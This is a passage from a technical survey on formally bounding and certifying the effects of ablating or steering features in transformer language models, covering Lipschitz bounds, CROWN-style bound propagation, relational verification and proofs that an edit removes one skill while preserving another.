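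The calculated bound seems very loose, since the model's activations stay below 160, and they probably would not if it really amplified small changes $10^{264}$-fold. Newhouse and colleagues also conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. Some of the looseness could come from their rules for combining layers, which they chose for simplicity.

### An attention bound on a real model

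For an existing language model, Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives the slope of an attention head's output with respect to one earlier token. Let $a$ be the head's output, $u_j$ the normalized vector at the earlier position, $p_j$ the attention weight it receives, $v_j$ its value vector, $q$ the query and $d_h$ the head's dimension. Then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}=p_jW_V+p_j\,(v_j-a)\,\frac{(W_K^{\top}q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

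The first term comes from the change in what the token contributes if its attention weight stays fixed. The second comes from the change in attention, and vanishes if the token's value already equals the head's output. Both are proportional to $p_j$, so a token that receives almost no attention can have only a small effect at first. Taking norms gives

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}\right\rVert\le p_j\lVert W_V\rVert+p_j\lVert v_j-a\rVert\,\frac{\lVert W_K\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

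The right-hand side uses activations from an actual run. Khemais also gives a looser version that replaces $\lVert v_j-a\rVert$ and $\lVert q\rVert$ with limits computed from the weights alone.

Khemais checked both bounds at 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model. The sites covered six attention heads between layers 1 and 28, with two earlier tokens for each head. Khemais estimated the true slope at each site from 24 small random changes, and neither bound ever fell below the estimate. The bound that used real activations was 12 to 111 times the estimate, with a median of 71 times. The looser bound had a median of 170,000 times the estimate and a maximum of 4.2 million times.

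Some of that gap probably comes from the test. In a space of more than a thousand dimensions, 24 random directions are unlikely to include the most sensitive one, so the estimates are probably too low. For the same reason, finding no violations is only a weak check. The derivation guarantees the bound, and the experiment is mainly a way to catch mistakes in the algebra.

The bound covers one head in one layer and leaves out changes at the attending position, where the query also changes. Khemais had hoped to chain the bound across all the layers between two ablated components, but leaves this open because multiplying the layers' bounds could make the result vacuous. If each layer's bound were too high by the median factor of 71, the product over ten layers would be too high by a factor of about $3\times10^{18}$. The same problem arises when proving how a transcoder's errors carry through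 later layers.

### A cap from the final normalization

A much simpler argument avoids depth altogether. Before computing the logits, a transformer normalizes the residual stream once more. The vector $x$ divided by its root mean square has length at most $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, whatever happened in the earlier layers. Let $w$ be the difference between the vectors that read off two tokens' logits. With RMSNorm, the logit margin is the dot product of that rescaled vector with $\gamma\odot w$, so it lies between $-C$ and $C$, where

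$$C=\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\;\lVert\gamma\odot w\rVert$$

Any two margins in this range differ by at most $2C$, which bounds the effect of every intervention before the final normalization, on every prompt. The same bound holds for LayerNorm, because its extra constant cancels when one margin is subtracted from another.

With 4,096 dimensions and $\lVert\gamma\odot w\rVert=1$, the cap is 128, far below $2^{64}$, and computing it requires only the norm of one vector. But it can never show that the model's answer stays the same after an edit. If the original margin is 5, for example, the cap still allows a new margin as low as −64. The cap is best used when a layer-by-layer bound comes out higher. It also supplies the fixed range that some statistical guarantees require.

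### Exact formulas at the last layer

If the edit comes after the last attention and MLP layers, only normalization and a matrix remain, and there is no need for a general Lipschitz bound. Suppose a feature of the final residual stream has activation $z$ and decoder direction $d$. Leaving aside the tiny $\varepsilon$, the margin after ablation is

$$m'=\frac{\text{rms}(h)}{\text{rms}(h-zd)}\left[m-\frac{z}{\text{rms}(h)}\;w\cdot(\gamma\odot d)\right]$$

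where $m$ is the original margin and rms is the root mean square. The fraction in front is positive, so the sign of the bracket alone decides which of the two tokens ranks higher.

For example, suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a root mean square of 2, so its length is 128. Let $d$ have length 1, $z=6$, $w\cdot(\gamma\odot d)=0.5$ and $m=5$. The bracket is $5-1.5=3.5$. Removing a vector of length 6 leaves the stream with a length between 122 and 134, so the fraction is between 0.955 and 1.05. The new margin is therefore between 3.3 and 3.7, which means the ablation lowers it by 1.3 to 1.7. This establishes both the size and the direction of the effect, which the Lipschitz bound could not.

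Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, derive the corresponding formula for directional ablation, which removes the stream's whole component along a direction $u$ of length 1, instead of the amount that a dictionary's encoder assigns to it. If $\ell(h)$ is the vector of all the logits and $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$, the new logits are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\left[\ell(h)-\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\;\kappa\,W_U(\gamma\odot u)\right]$$

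Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. Ablation at this point adds the same pattern of changes across the vocabulary for every prompt. The prompt affects only the pattern's strength and sign, through $\kappa$, and the overall scale. In tests on eight models, the formula correctly predicted the first token after the edit on 96.1 percent of prompts, so even an exact formula needs checking against the software that runs the model.

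This is a limitation because researchers usually steer or ablate in the middle layers. For those edits, the formula still describes the last step, but we also need to bound how the edit changes the stream that reaches that step.

### Typical sensitivity and the worst case

A general Lipschitz bound has to cover the most sensitive direction, which may not be the feature's direction $d$. For a single output $G$, such as a logit margin, the slope along a $d$ of length 1 is $\nabla G\cdot d$, while the Lipschitz constant uses the full length of the gradient $\nabla G$. In 4,096 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 64 times smaller than the gradient's length. Decoder directions aren't random, but bounding $\nabla G\cdot d$ over the whole set can still give a much tighter result than a bound that doesn't use $d$.

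For steering with $h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$, the Lipschitz bound grows in proportion to $|\alpha|$. But Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the logits of a normalized transformer approach a fixed limit as $\alpha$ grows, because the steering vector comes to dominate the residual stream. The output then depends on $v$ and hardly at all on the prompt. At high strengths, the cap from the final normalization therefore describes the effect better than the linear bound.

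At low steering strengths, a small change in average loss can hide large changes for individual tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, weak steering raises the average loss in proportion to $\alpha^2$, with no linear term. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same shape near zero. Weak steering makes some correct next tokens more likely and others less likely, and these first-order changes cancel on average, but they can be large for any one token. As $\alpha$ increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, so a test at full strength can miss the largest change, while a Lipschitz bound covers all the strengths in between.

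Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define an average measure of sensitivity. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of slopes from a layer's residual stream to all the logits on prompt $x$. They average over a distribution of prompts:

$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\bigr]$$

The average squared size of the first-order effect of a direction $d$ is $d^{\top}\Sigma d$. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank of $\Sigma$, which counts how many directions share the sensitivity. If the output were equally sensitive to ten directions and insensitive to the rest, the causal dimensionality would be 10.

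One indirect estimate of feature effects used sparse autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose estimated effect passed a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold. This suggests that many of the extra features in a large dictionary have little effect on the model's output on typical text, which could help someone decide which features to certify first.

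The estimated dimensionality was about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, but the 95 percent interval ran from 545 to 5,130, far above the maximum, so the data barely constrain the estimate. The gradient-based scores used for the feature counts had a correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, which swaps in activations from another run, but only 0.36 with zero ablation, so they poorly predict the effect of switching a feature off.

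No such average can replace a worst-case slope. In the toy model, the average squared slope is 1 for any distribution over contexts with $h_2$ strictly between 0 and 1, but ablation in those contexts can lower the output by almost 3 or raise it by almost 1.

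## Linear bound propagation for ablation and steering

Neural network verifiers bound an output over a whole set of inputs and, unlike a Lipschitz constant, keep track of its sign. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Take the toy model again:

$$y = h_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ each range from 0 to 1. Both ReLU inputs then lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least $0+0-2=-2$ and at most $1+2-0=3$.

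The true range is −1 to 3. Reaching −2 would require $h_1=0$ in the first term and $h_1=1$ in the last. Interval bounds allow such impossible combinations because they treat terms that share an input as independent, and the resulting error grows with every layer.

### CROWN

CROWN avoids much of this error by expressing its bounds as linear functions of the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe how it treats a ReLU whose input $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$ the output is $v$, and if $u\le0$ the output is 0. Otherwise the ReLU is "unstable", and CROWN puts one straight line below its graph and one above:

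$$\alpha v \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l)$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. For a lower bound on the output, a ReLU with a positive weight gets its lower line and one with a negative weight gets its upper line.
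3. Write each $v$ in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then minimise the resulting linear function over the input set.

In the toy model $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the upper line is $(v+1)/2$. The lower bound is

$$y \;\ge\; h_1 + 2\alpha(h_1+h_2-1) - (h_1-h_2+1) \;=\; 2\alpha h_1 + (1+2\alpha)h_2 - 1 - 2\alpha$$

The first $h_1$ cancels with the $h_1$ from the last term, which interval bounds don't capture. Both remaining coefficients are nonnegative, so the bound is smallest at $h_1=h_2=0$, where it equals $-1-2\alpha$.

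The lower bound is −3 with $\alpha=1$, which is worse than the interval bound, and −1 with $\alpha=0$, which is exact. The upper bound is 3 for every slope, which is also exact. Because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, a verifier can search for the slope with the best lower bound by gradient ascent and stop at any step. This version is called α-CROWN.

A deeper network also needs the limits $l$ and $u$ for each hidden neuron. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that the simplest method, which also gives the tightest limits, is to run the same procedure with that neuron as the output. One run takes about as much computation as a gradient.

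### Branching

If the bound is too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. It can divide the input set, or it can split on an unstable neuron's positive and negative cases. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each of those two cases, so it needs no relaxation.

Plain CROWN can't make full use of such a case, because it still minimises over the whole input set. β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, includes the case's condition in the bound. Where $v\ge0$, subtracting $\beta v$ from a lower bound leaves it valid for any $\beta\ge0$, and a good choice of $\beta$ raises the minimum. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, it can give an exact answer, but $n$ unstable neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. Graphics processors help by bounding tens of thousands of cases at once.

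### An intervention as a set of inputs

To apply this to a feature, treat the layers after the edit as the network and the edited activation as its input. Write the activation as

$$h = r + t\,d, \qquad 0 \le t \le T, \quad r \in R$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction, $t$ is the strength of the feature and $r$ is everything else in the activation. The input set is a segment along $d$ combined with a region $R$ of contexts. For steering, $T$ is the largest strength that anyone intends to use. For ablation, it is the highest activation that the feature can reach. Letting $t$ and $r$ vary independently adds combinations that no prompt produces, such as a strong activation in a context where the encoder would keep the feature off. The bound stays sound but becomes looser.

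On a single prompt $r$ is fixed, so we only need to bound the output over the segment. This is true even for a feature active at fifty positions, because one number can scale all its contributions together. A segment is easy to subdivide. In the toy model with $h_2=0.2$, interval bounds over the whole segment from $h_1=0$ to $h_1=1$ give an output between −1.6 and 1.4. Cutting the segment at 0.2 and 0.8 gives three pieces on which both ReLUs are linear. CROWN is then exact on each piece, and together the pieces give the true range of −0.4 to 0.2. In a large model we don't know where the bends are, but we can cut the segment into equal pieces, and a thousand pieces need only a thousand bound computations.

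A region of contexts has far more dimensions. Halving every side of a box in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream produces $2^{768}$ boxes, or about $10^{231}$, for a single token position. Verifiers are therefore designed to split only the coordinates that contribute most to the looseness of the bound. Li and colleagues describe one rule that splits the coordinate with the largest product of width and coefficient in the current linear bound. This works well if a few coordinates account for most of the looseness, which is not guaranteed.

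### Bounding both runs together

The downstream effect is a difference between two runs, and bounding each run separately and then subtracting can give very loose bounds. If we add $10h_2$ to the toy model's output, the output is $14h_2-1$ with the feature on, which lies between −1 and 13, and $10h_2$ with it off, which lies between 0 and 10. Subtracting these ranges puts the effect between −11 and 13, but the true effect is still $4h_2-1$, between −1 and 3. The bound of −11 combines $h_2=0$ in the run with the feature on with $h_2=1$ in the run with it off. In a language model, most of the output comes from the rest of the prompt, as most of it comes from $10h_2$ here, so this error can easily be much larger than the effect of one feature.

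Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) met the same problem in *ReluDiff* when comparing a network with a compressed copy of itself. As a test, they tried to use two existing verifiers to prove that two identical networks give the same output. They gave both verifiers a combined network in which the copies shared an input, but one could not prove the outputs equal however long it ran, and the other timed out after several hours.

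Even when the copies share an input, relaxing each copy's ReLU separately can give a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(v)-\text{ReLU}(v)$ is always 0, but for $v$ between −1 and 1, CROWN's upper bound is $(v+1)/2-\alpha v$, which is 0.5 even with the best slope, $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

Paulsen and colleagues solved this by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounding the difference between them layer by layer. *NeuroDiff* (2020) gives a small example in which bounding the two networks separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while the paired method puts it between −3.11 and 2.56. On 842 properties of small networks, their tool ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

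An ablation compares two runs of the same downstream layers with different activations. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study this kind of comparison for pairs of nearby inputs. If a ReLU's input differs by $\Delta v$ between the runs, its output differs by something between 0 and $\Delta v$, because a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change. When $\Delta v$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, this gives the linear bounds

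$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta v)}{u-l} \;\le\; \Delta\text{ReLU} \;\le\; \frac{u\,(\Delta v-l)}{u-l}$$

In the toy model, ablation lowers both ReLU inputs by exactly 1, so each ReLU's output falls by between 0 and 1. The effect is therefore at least $1+0-2=-1$ and at most $1+2-0=3$, and these bounds are exact. The term $10h_2$ drops out because $h_2$ is the same in both runs.

Combining these differences with bounds on the individual runs can also show the direction of the effect. Suppose $h_2$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With the feature on, the first ReLU outputs between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. With it off, both output 0. The effect is therefore at least $1+1-1=1$, the same lower bound the signed slopes gave earlier.

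Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, branches on the sign of a difference instead of the sign of a single neuron. On 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, it was faster and solved more problems than methods that branch on individual neurons. Feature interventions need fewer such branches at first because, ignoring normalization, a steering vector changes each neuron in the next MLP layer by a known multiple of $t$, so the sign of the change is already known.

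Hadad and colleagues also combine two computations in one verification problem when they certify circuits in image models. They stack the full model and a copy of the circuit on a shared input layer and pass both to the verifier α,β-CROWN. To let the replacement values vary, they give the full model a separate input and copy its activations into the parts of the other network outside the circuit. The verifier still relaxes the two copies' neurons separately, so it may need branching to account for cancellations between them.

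### What a JumpReLU threshold does

Steering by a fixed amount doesn't involve the feature's encoder, but a proof about ablation does if the proof ties the feature's activation to the context. A proof about a replacement model involves every feature's encoder. In the cross-layer transcoders described earlier, each encoder ends in a JumpReLU with a threshold $\theta$.

If the preactivation $v$ can lie on both sides of the threshold, and $l\le0$, the tightest straight-line bounds are

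$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{u\,(v-\theta)}{u-\theta}\right) \;\le\; \text{JumpReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

The upper line is the same as for a ReLU, but the lower bound stays at zero until the threshold. With $\theta=2.5$, $l=-1$ and $u=4$, the bounds at $v=2.5$ are 0 and 2.8. The same kind of bounds for an ordinary ReLU would be 2.5 and 2.8.

Shrinking the input set doesn't remove this gap. If $v$ lies between 2.4 and 2.6, an ordinary ReLU needs no relaxation because its input is always positive. A JumpReLU may still output 0 or slightly more than 2.5, so any pair of straight lines around its graph must be at least 2.5 apart at the threshold. The paired bounds are also looser, because a JumpReLU can enlarge a change. In the earlier example, a fall of 1.8 in the preactivation lowered the activation by 3.9. In general, the output can change by up to $|\Delta v|+\theta$.

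The remedy is to cut the input set at the threshold, since the function is linear on each side. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, do this for the unit step, which has a similar jump, and also give a relaxation that avoids the cut. They note that the exact method is hard to scale because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ablating one feature at one position requires one cut, while a replacement model needs one for every feature that might cross its threshold anywhere in the input set.

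### Extending the method to attention

Attention multiplies numbers that can both vary, which an ordinary MLP layer doesn't do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced the first verification method for transformers by finding linear bounds for such products. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

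Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ gives the lower bound on $xy$, and expanding $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge0$ gives the upper bound. An attention score is a sum of products between the entries of a query, computed from the attending position, and those of a key, computed from the position it may read. The method breaks softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and more products. Further products combine the attention weights with the values. Each of these nonlinear steps has its own relaxation, which further loosens the bounds.

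Shi and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. They certified how far one word's vector could move without changing the predicted label, and compared this radius with the distance to the nearest word that would change the label. On Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 48 percent of that distance with one layer, 14 percent with two and 7 percent with three. With three layers, interval bounds certified a radius about 100 million times smaller than the method's.

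To get even these results, Shi and colleagues had to use an easier model. They removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, which made the bounds tighter, and they judged BERT too difficult to verify tightly. The percentages also don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the method. The true safe radius could be well below the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, because a vector that matches no word might change it at a much shorter distance.

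### The conic certificate

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) measures how much of the looseness comes from the method by comparing bounds with true worst cases. It considers a single attention head. Each normalized token vector entering the head may vary within a small set, and the task is to bound the head's output along a chosen direction. This could be a steering direction or, if the final normalization is frozen, the difference between two tokens' logit vectors.

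Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies a varying query by a varying key. For the softmax alone, with fixed values and scores that can vary independently within given ranges, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case. With the query-key product included, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens in high-dimensional boxes, one of them the query. Once the score between them can vary by a little more than 1, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

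The exact worst case is efficient to compute when the query is fixed. This applies to steering only at earlier positions, and only as far as the next attention layer, because the vector at the final position does not change before then. The exact worst case is also efficient to compute when each token comes from a list of possible substitutes, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with prompt length. Such lists describe real prompts, not just small perturbations around one, but the method applies directly only to first-layer heads, since later heads read vectors that already mix information from several tokens.

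For the remaining cases, Ataei gives a fast bound and a slower, more accurate one. The fast bound works out separate ranges for each token's attention weight and value, then combines the most favourable weight with the most favourable value. This combination can be impossible if the movement that raises a token's attention also lowers its value. As the permitted movement $\rho$ shrinks, the gap between this bound and the true worst case shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, but so does the output's range, so the gap remains the same fraction of that range. Ataei calls this first-order accuracy.

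The slower bound has second-order accuracy, so its gap shrinks like $\rho^2$ and becomes negligible compared with the range. It introduces a variable for each product of two unknowns, such as an attention weight times a token's movement, and puts all these variables in one matrix. This matrix has rank one for any actual input, but the method requires only that it be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex and solvable with standard solvers. The method represents the exponential in softmax exactly from below and by a straight line from above, and the gap between the line and the curve shrinks with the square of the interval's width.

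Solvers stop at approximate answers, which can make a bound unsound. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, 230 of 60,154 cases had a solver value below an output that some permitted input reached. The final certificates use a correction that gives a valid bound even when the solver stops early.

Ataei compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's range. "Movement" is the radius of the ball around each token, as a percentage of the token vector's length.

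| Query | Movement | Interval bounds | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The new certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN's gap also shrank roughly like $\rho^2$ in these tests, so it has a larger constant but no worse order. But CROWN was much faster, taking at most 0.02 seconds per case. The certificate's median time was 22 seconds with a varying query and five tokens in view, and more than six minutes for one head with 13 tokens.

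The movements in the table are small because GPT-2's attention scores are very sensitive. Second-order accuracy helps only when the attention weights change little, which requires tokens to move by less than about 0.4 percent of their length. At 1 percent, 94 percent of the cases fell in a range where every method was loose on artificial heads. Branching on the scores helps there because there are only as many scores as tokens in view. With 24 solver runs per head, branching reduced the median gap at 1 percent movement from 8.7 to 2.0 percent of the output's range.

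### A sum of maxima, and the factor 767

Ataei also explains why linear bound propagation is loose and why better slopes can't fix it. The explanation starts from the difference between each operation and its tangent at the unmodified input. For a simple curved operation, this difference is $\tfrac12\kappa s^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature and $s$ is the change in the operation's input, which ranges from $-\omega$ to $\omega$.

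To bound this curve from above, linear bound propagation needs a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole interval. At both ends the line must be at least $\tfrac12\kappa\omega^2$, and the height of a line at the midpoint is the average of its heights at the ends. So it must be at least $\tfrac12\kappa\omega^2$ at $s=0$ too, where the curve itself is zero. The unmodified input puts every operation at its midpoint at once. Adding up the lines there shows that the bound $U$ satisfies

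$$U \;\ge\; \sum_o \tfrac12\kappa_o\omega_o^2, \qquad\text{while the true maximum is}\qquad \max_{\delta}\ \sum_o \tfrac12\kappa_o\, s_o(\delta)^2$$

when all the curvatures are positive. Here $\delta$ is the change to the model's activations. The bound adds up the separate maxima, although a single $\delta$ may not be able to reach them all.

The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. If $\delta$ has length at most $\rho$ and $d$ coordinates with mean $\bar\delta$, the curved part of the variance is

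$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2$$

The sum of squares can't exceed $\rho^2$, so the true maximum is $\rho^2/d$. But any one of the terms $\delta_i-\bar\delta$ can reach $\rho\sqrt{1-1/d}$ if $\delta$ puts nearly all its length into that coordinate. Linear bound propagation allows every coordinate to do this at once:

$$\frac1d\cdot d\cdot\rho^2\left(1-\frac1d\right)=\frac{(d-1)\,\rho^2}{d}$$

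This bound is $d-1$ times the true value, or 767 times for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. This holds for any choice of lines, so optimising the slopes doesn't help. The factor applies only to the curved part of the change. CROWN handles the linear part without this overestimate, so the overestimate is less severe when the movement is small.

Ataei checked the prediction on whole GPT-2 blocks by letting one token move and bounding the curved part of the effect on a head in the next block. In the median case, the sum of maxima was 140 times the true maximum. For movements of up to 0.1 percent, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times this sum, so the theory accounts for most of the bound's looseness.

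Steering on a single prompt avoids the factor of 767. Along a segment, each coordinate's change is a fixed multiple of the same strength $t$, so all the changes reach their maxima at the end of the segment, and the sum of their maxima equals the maximum of their sum. Terms with opposite signs can still fail to cancel, but cutting the segment into shorter pieces reduces that error.

### Comparison with ordinary steering

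Ordinary interventions are much larger than 0.4 percent of a token vector's length. As a rough estimate, if an activation were the sum of 100 features (a typical number to be active at once), all perpendicular and equal in size, each would have $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 10 percent, of its length. Ablating one would move the activation 25 times as far as the limit for second-order accuracy allows. Ablation would stay within the limit only if the feature accounted for less than 1/62,500 of the activation's squared length. Steering is often stronger than ablation, and Guo and colleagues tested it at up to five times a feature's maximum activation.

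The 0.4 percent limit comes from tests in which every token could move in any direction, including those to which the head is most sensitive. A particular decoder direction may change the attention scores much less. On a single prompt, a verifier can also split a 10 percent segment into 13 pieces, so that every point is within 0.4 percent of the middle of its piece. The size of ordinary steering therefore does not prevent a verifier from bounding its effect on one head for one prompt.

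Subdividing a region of contexts on that scale isn't feasible. Certifying a feature's effect across different prompts therefore requires another way to describe the prompts, such as Ataei's lists of possible tokens, and a way to carry the bound beyond the first layer.

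## Proving what an edit removes and preserves

A skill can survive a large change in the output. Suppose a harmful answer's logit is 10 above that of the next-highest answer, and a certificate shows that ablating a feature reduces this gap by between 4 and 9. The harmful answer still has the highest logit. Neel Somani, an independent researcher, argues in the post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* that the field should aim for a different kind of proof, which shows that an intervention removes a failure on a stated set of inputs and does no damage elsewhere in that set.

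Uddin and colleagues prove claims of this kind for small networks. An earlier system, BlockCert, also certifies weight edits, but its certificates only bound how far the outputs move on a finite list of prompts.

### Removal, preservation and the certified radius

The networks have one output number for each skill, and a skill counts as present on an input if its number is positive. This presupposes a checkable rule for where the skill should appear. Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ the edited one. The removal claim described earlier, for skill A over a region $R_A$, is then

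$$f_A(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g_A(x) \le 0 \qquad \text{for every } x \in R_A$$

Proving that an edit preserves skill B requires showing that the edited network's output for B is positive throughout a region where the skill should operate and zero or less throughout another region where it should not.

To find the certified radius of a claim, Uddin and colleagues expand its region by $\varepsilon$ on every side and look for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which they can still prove the claim. A claim that holds on an expanded region also holds on every smaller one, so they can search by bisection. Locating the radius to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes at most 12 proof attempts.

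In one toy model, skill B should be on whenever the second input exceeds 0.5, and the region for the claim starts at 0.6. The certified radius was 0.0961, and the solver found an input just beyond it on which the claim fails. The radius therefore shows where the model's decision boundary lies, but it also depends on the gap the researchers left between the 0.5 threshold and the start of the region. If the region had started at 0.7, the radius would have been about 0.196 for the same model and edit.

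### An exact proof for a tiny transformer

For networks made of linear steps and ReLUs, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. They convert every weight to an exact fraction and write each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Then they have Z3 search the region for an input that violates the claim. Z3 either returns such an input or shows that none exists, which proves the claim. Unlike linear bound propagation, this method can prove every true claim about these networks, given enough time.

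Proofs about prompts also have to cover the choice of tokens. When the researchers had the solver choose a token at each position, the query timed out at every model size they tried. They made more progress by allowing any weighted average of the token embeddings. Most of these averages match no real token, but they include every real token's embedding, so a proof that holds for all of them covers every sequence of the chosen length. The researchers therefore don't have to certify a separate small region around each prompt.

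The method was applied to a transformer with an eight-dimensional residual stream, two attention heads and six token positions, which uses threshold gates instead of softmax. The circuit for skill A consisted of one attention head and three MLP neurons. Disabling only the attention head or only the neurons left skill A working. With the whole circuit ablated, the solver proved that skill A was removed and skill B preserved for all sequences. The proof also covered noise added to the embeddings, up to a radius of 0.0156 for removal and 0.0125 for preservation. Skill B's radius was 0.0344 before the edit, so the ablation preserved the skill but reduced its tolerance to noise by almost two thirds.

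The method can't scale much further. On a one-head version of this model, a query with noise took 230 seconds. The same query exceeded the five-minute limit when the residual stream had 12 dimensions instead of 8. With eight token positions instead of six, the blended tokens made the proof too loose to be conclusive.

### Softmax and layer normalization

Z3's linear arithmetic can't express the exponentials in softmax or the division in layer normalization, so for a standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues switch to CROWN, the linear bound propagation method described earlier. As a check, they ran both methods on a toy ReLU network and got the same radii.

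The transformer has two layers, four heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and the noise can vary in 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as in the exact proof. The researchers found no set of heads and neurons that they could ablate to remove skill A alone, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead. Skill A's accuracy fell to chance, while skill B's stayed at 100 percent. They also ran a gradient-based attack that searched for the smallest noise that would break each claim:

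| Claim | Certified radius | Radius at which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B is preserved, one claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B is preserved, the other claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radius lies between the two numbers in each row, so a tighter proof method could raise the certified radii by at most a factor of 3 to 10.

No proof method can extend the certified ball to another prompt, because the claim is false for some noise beyond the attack radius. The smallest single-token swap is about 324 times the certified radius for removal and 29 times the largest attack radius.

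In one experiment, Uddin and colleagues certified an edit to dictionary features in a toy model where a sparse autoencoder split skill A across three features. They clamped those features and proved that skill A was removed out to a radius of at least 0.5. Skill B's radius was 0.064, compared with 0.100 when they ablated neurons instead. The same prover therefore works for dictionary edits, at least in a network this small, but in this experiment the feature edit damaged skill B more than the neuron edit did.

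### Why no list of tests is enough

The background section mentioned that an ablation can pass any finite list of tests while the skill survives between them. The proof builds a network with a narrow spike. Take the first coordinate of every test input and choose an interval, from $c-w$ to $c+w$, that contains none of them. Three ReLU neurons can then compute

$$\text{tent}(x_0) = \beta\bigl[\text{ReLU}(x_0-c+w) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_0-c) + \text{ReLU}(x_0-c-w)\bigr]$$

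This function is zero up to $c-w$, rises in a straight line to $\beta w$ at $c$, falls back to zero at $c+w$ and stays there. The network adds the tent to its main pathway for skill A and subtracts a constant $\beta w/2$. Ablating the main pathway leaves

$$g_A(x) = \text{tent}(x_0) - \tfrac12\beta w$$

which is negative at every test point but positive near $c$.

Suppose the tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. With $c=0.55$, $w=0.04$ and $\beta=50$, the edited output is −1 at all eleven tests, but it rises to 1 at 0.55 and is positive between 0.53 and 0.57. Skill B uses separate neurons, so even a full proof that the edit preserves skill B would not reveal this peak. A gradient-based attack would probably miss it too, because the output is flat outside the tent.

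The same limitation applies when each test depends on earlier results. Any deterministic procedure of this kind that approves at least one good edit also approves a bad one. If the procedure approves an edit that removes the skill, adding a tent between the inputs it tested produces a bad edit with the same outputs on those inputs. The procedure therefore tests the same inputs, gets the same results and approves the bad edit too.

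The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random, though a similar argument limits them. If we cut the region into $N$ slabs and a tester makes $m$ queries, at least one slab has at most an $m/N$ chance of containing a query. The tester will miss a tent in that slab with probability at least $1-m/N$. Random testing can still bound the share of inputs on which the skill survives, but it can't bring that bound to zero.

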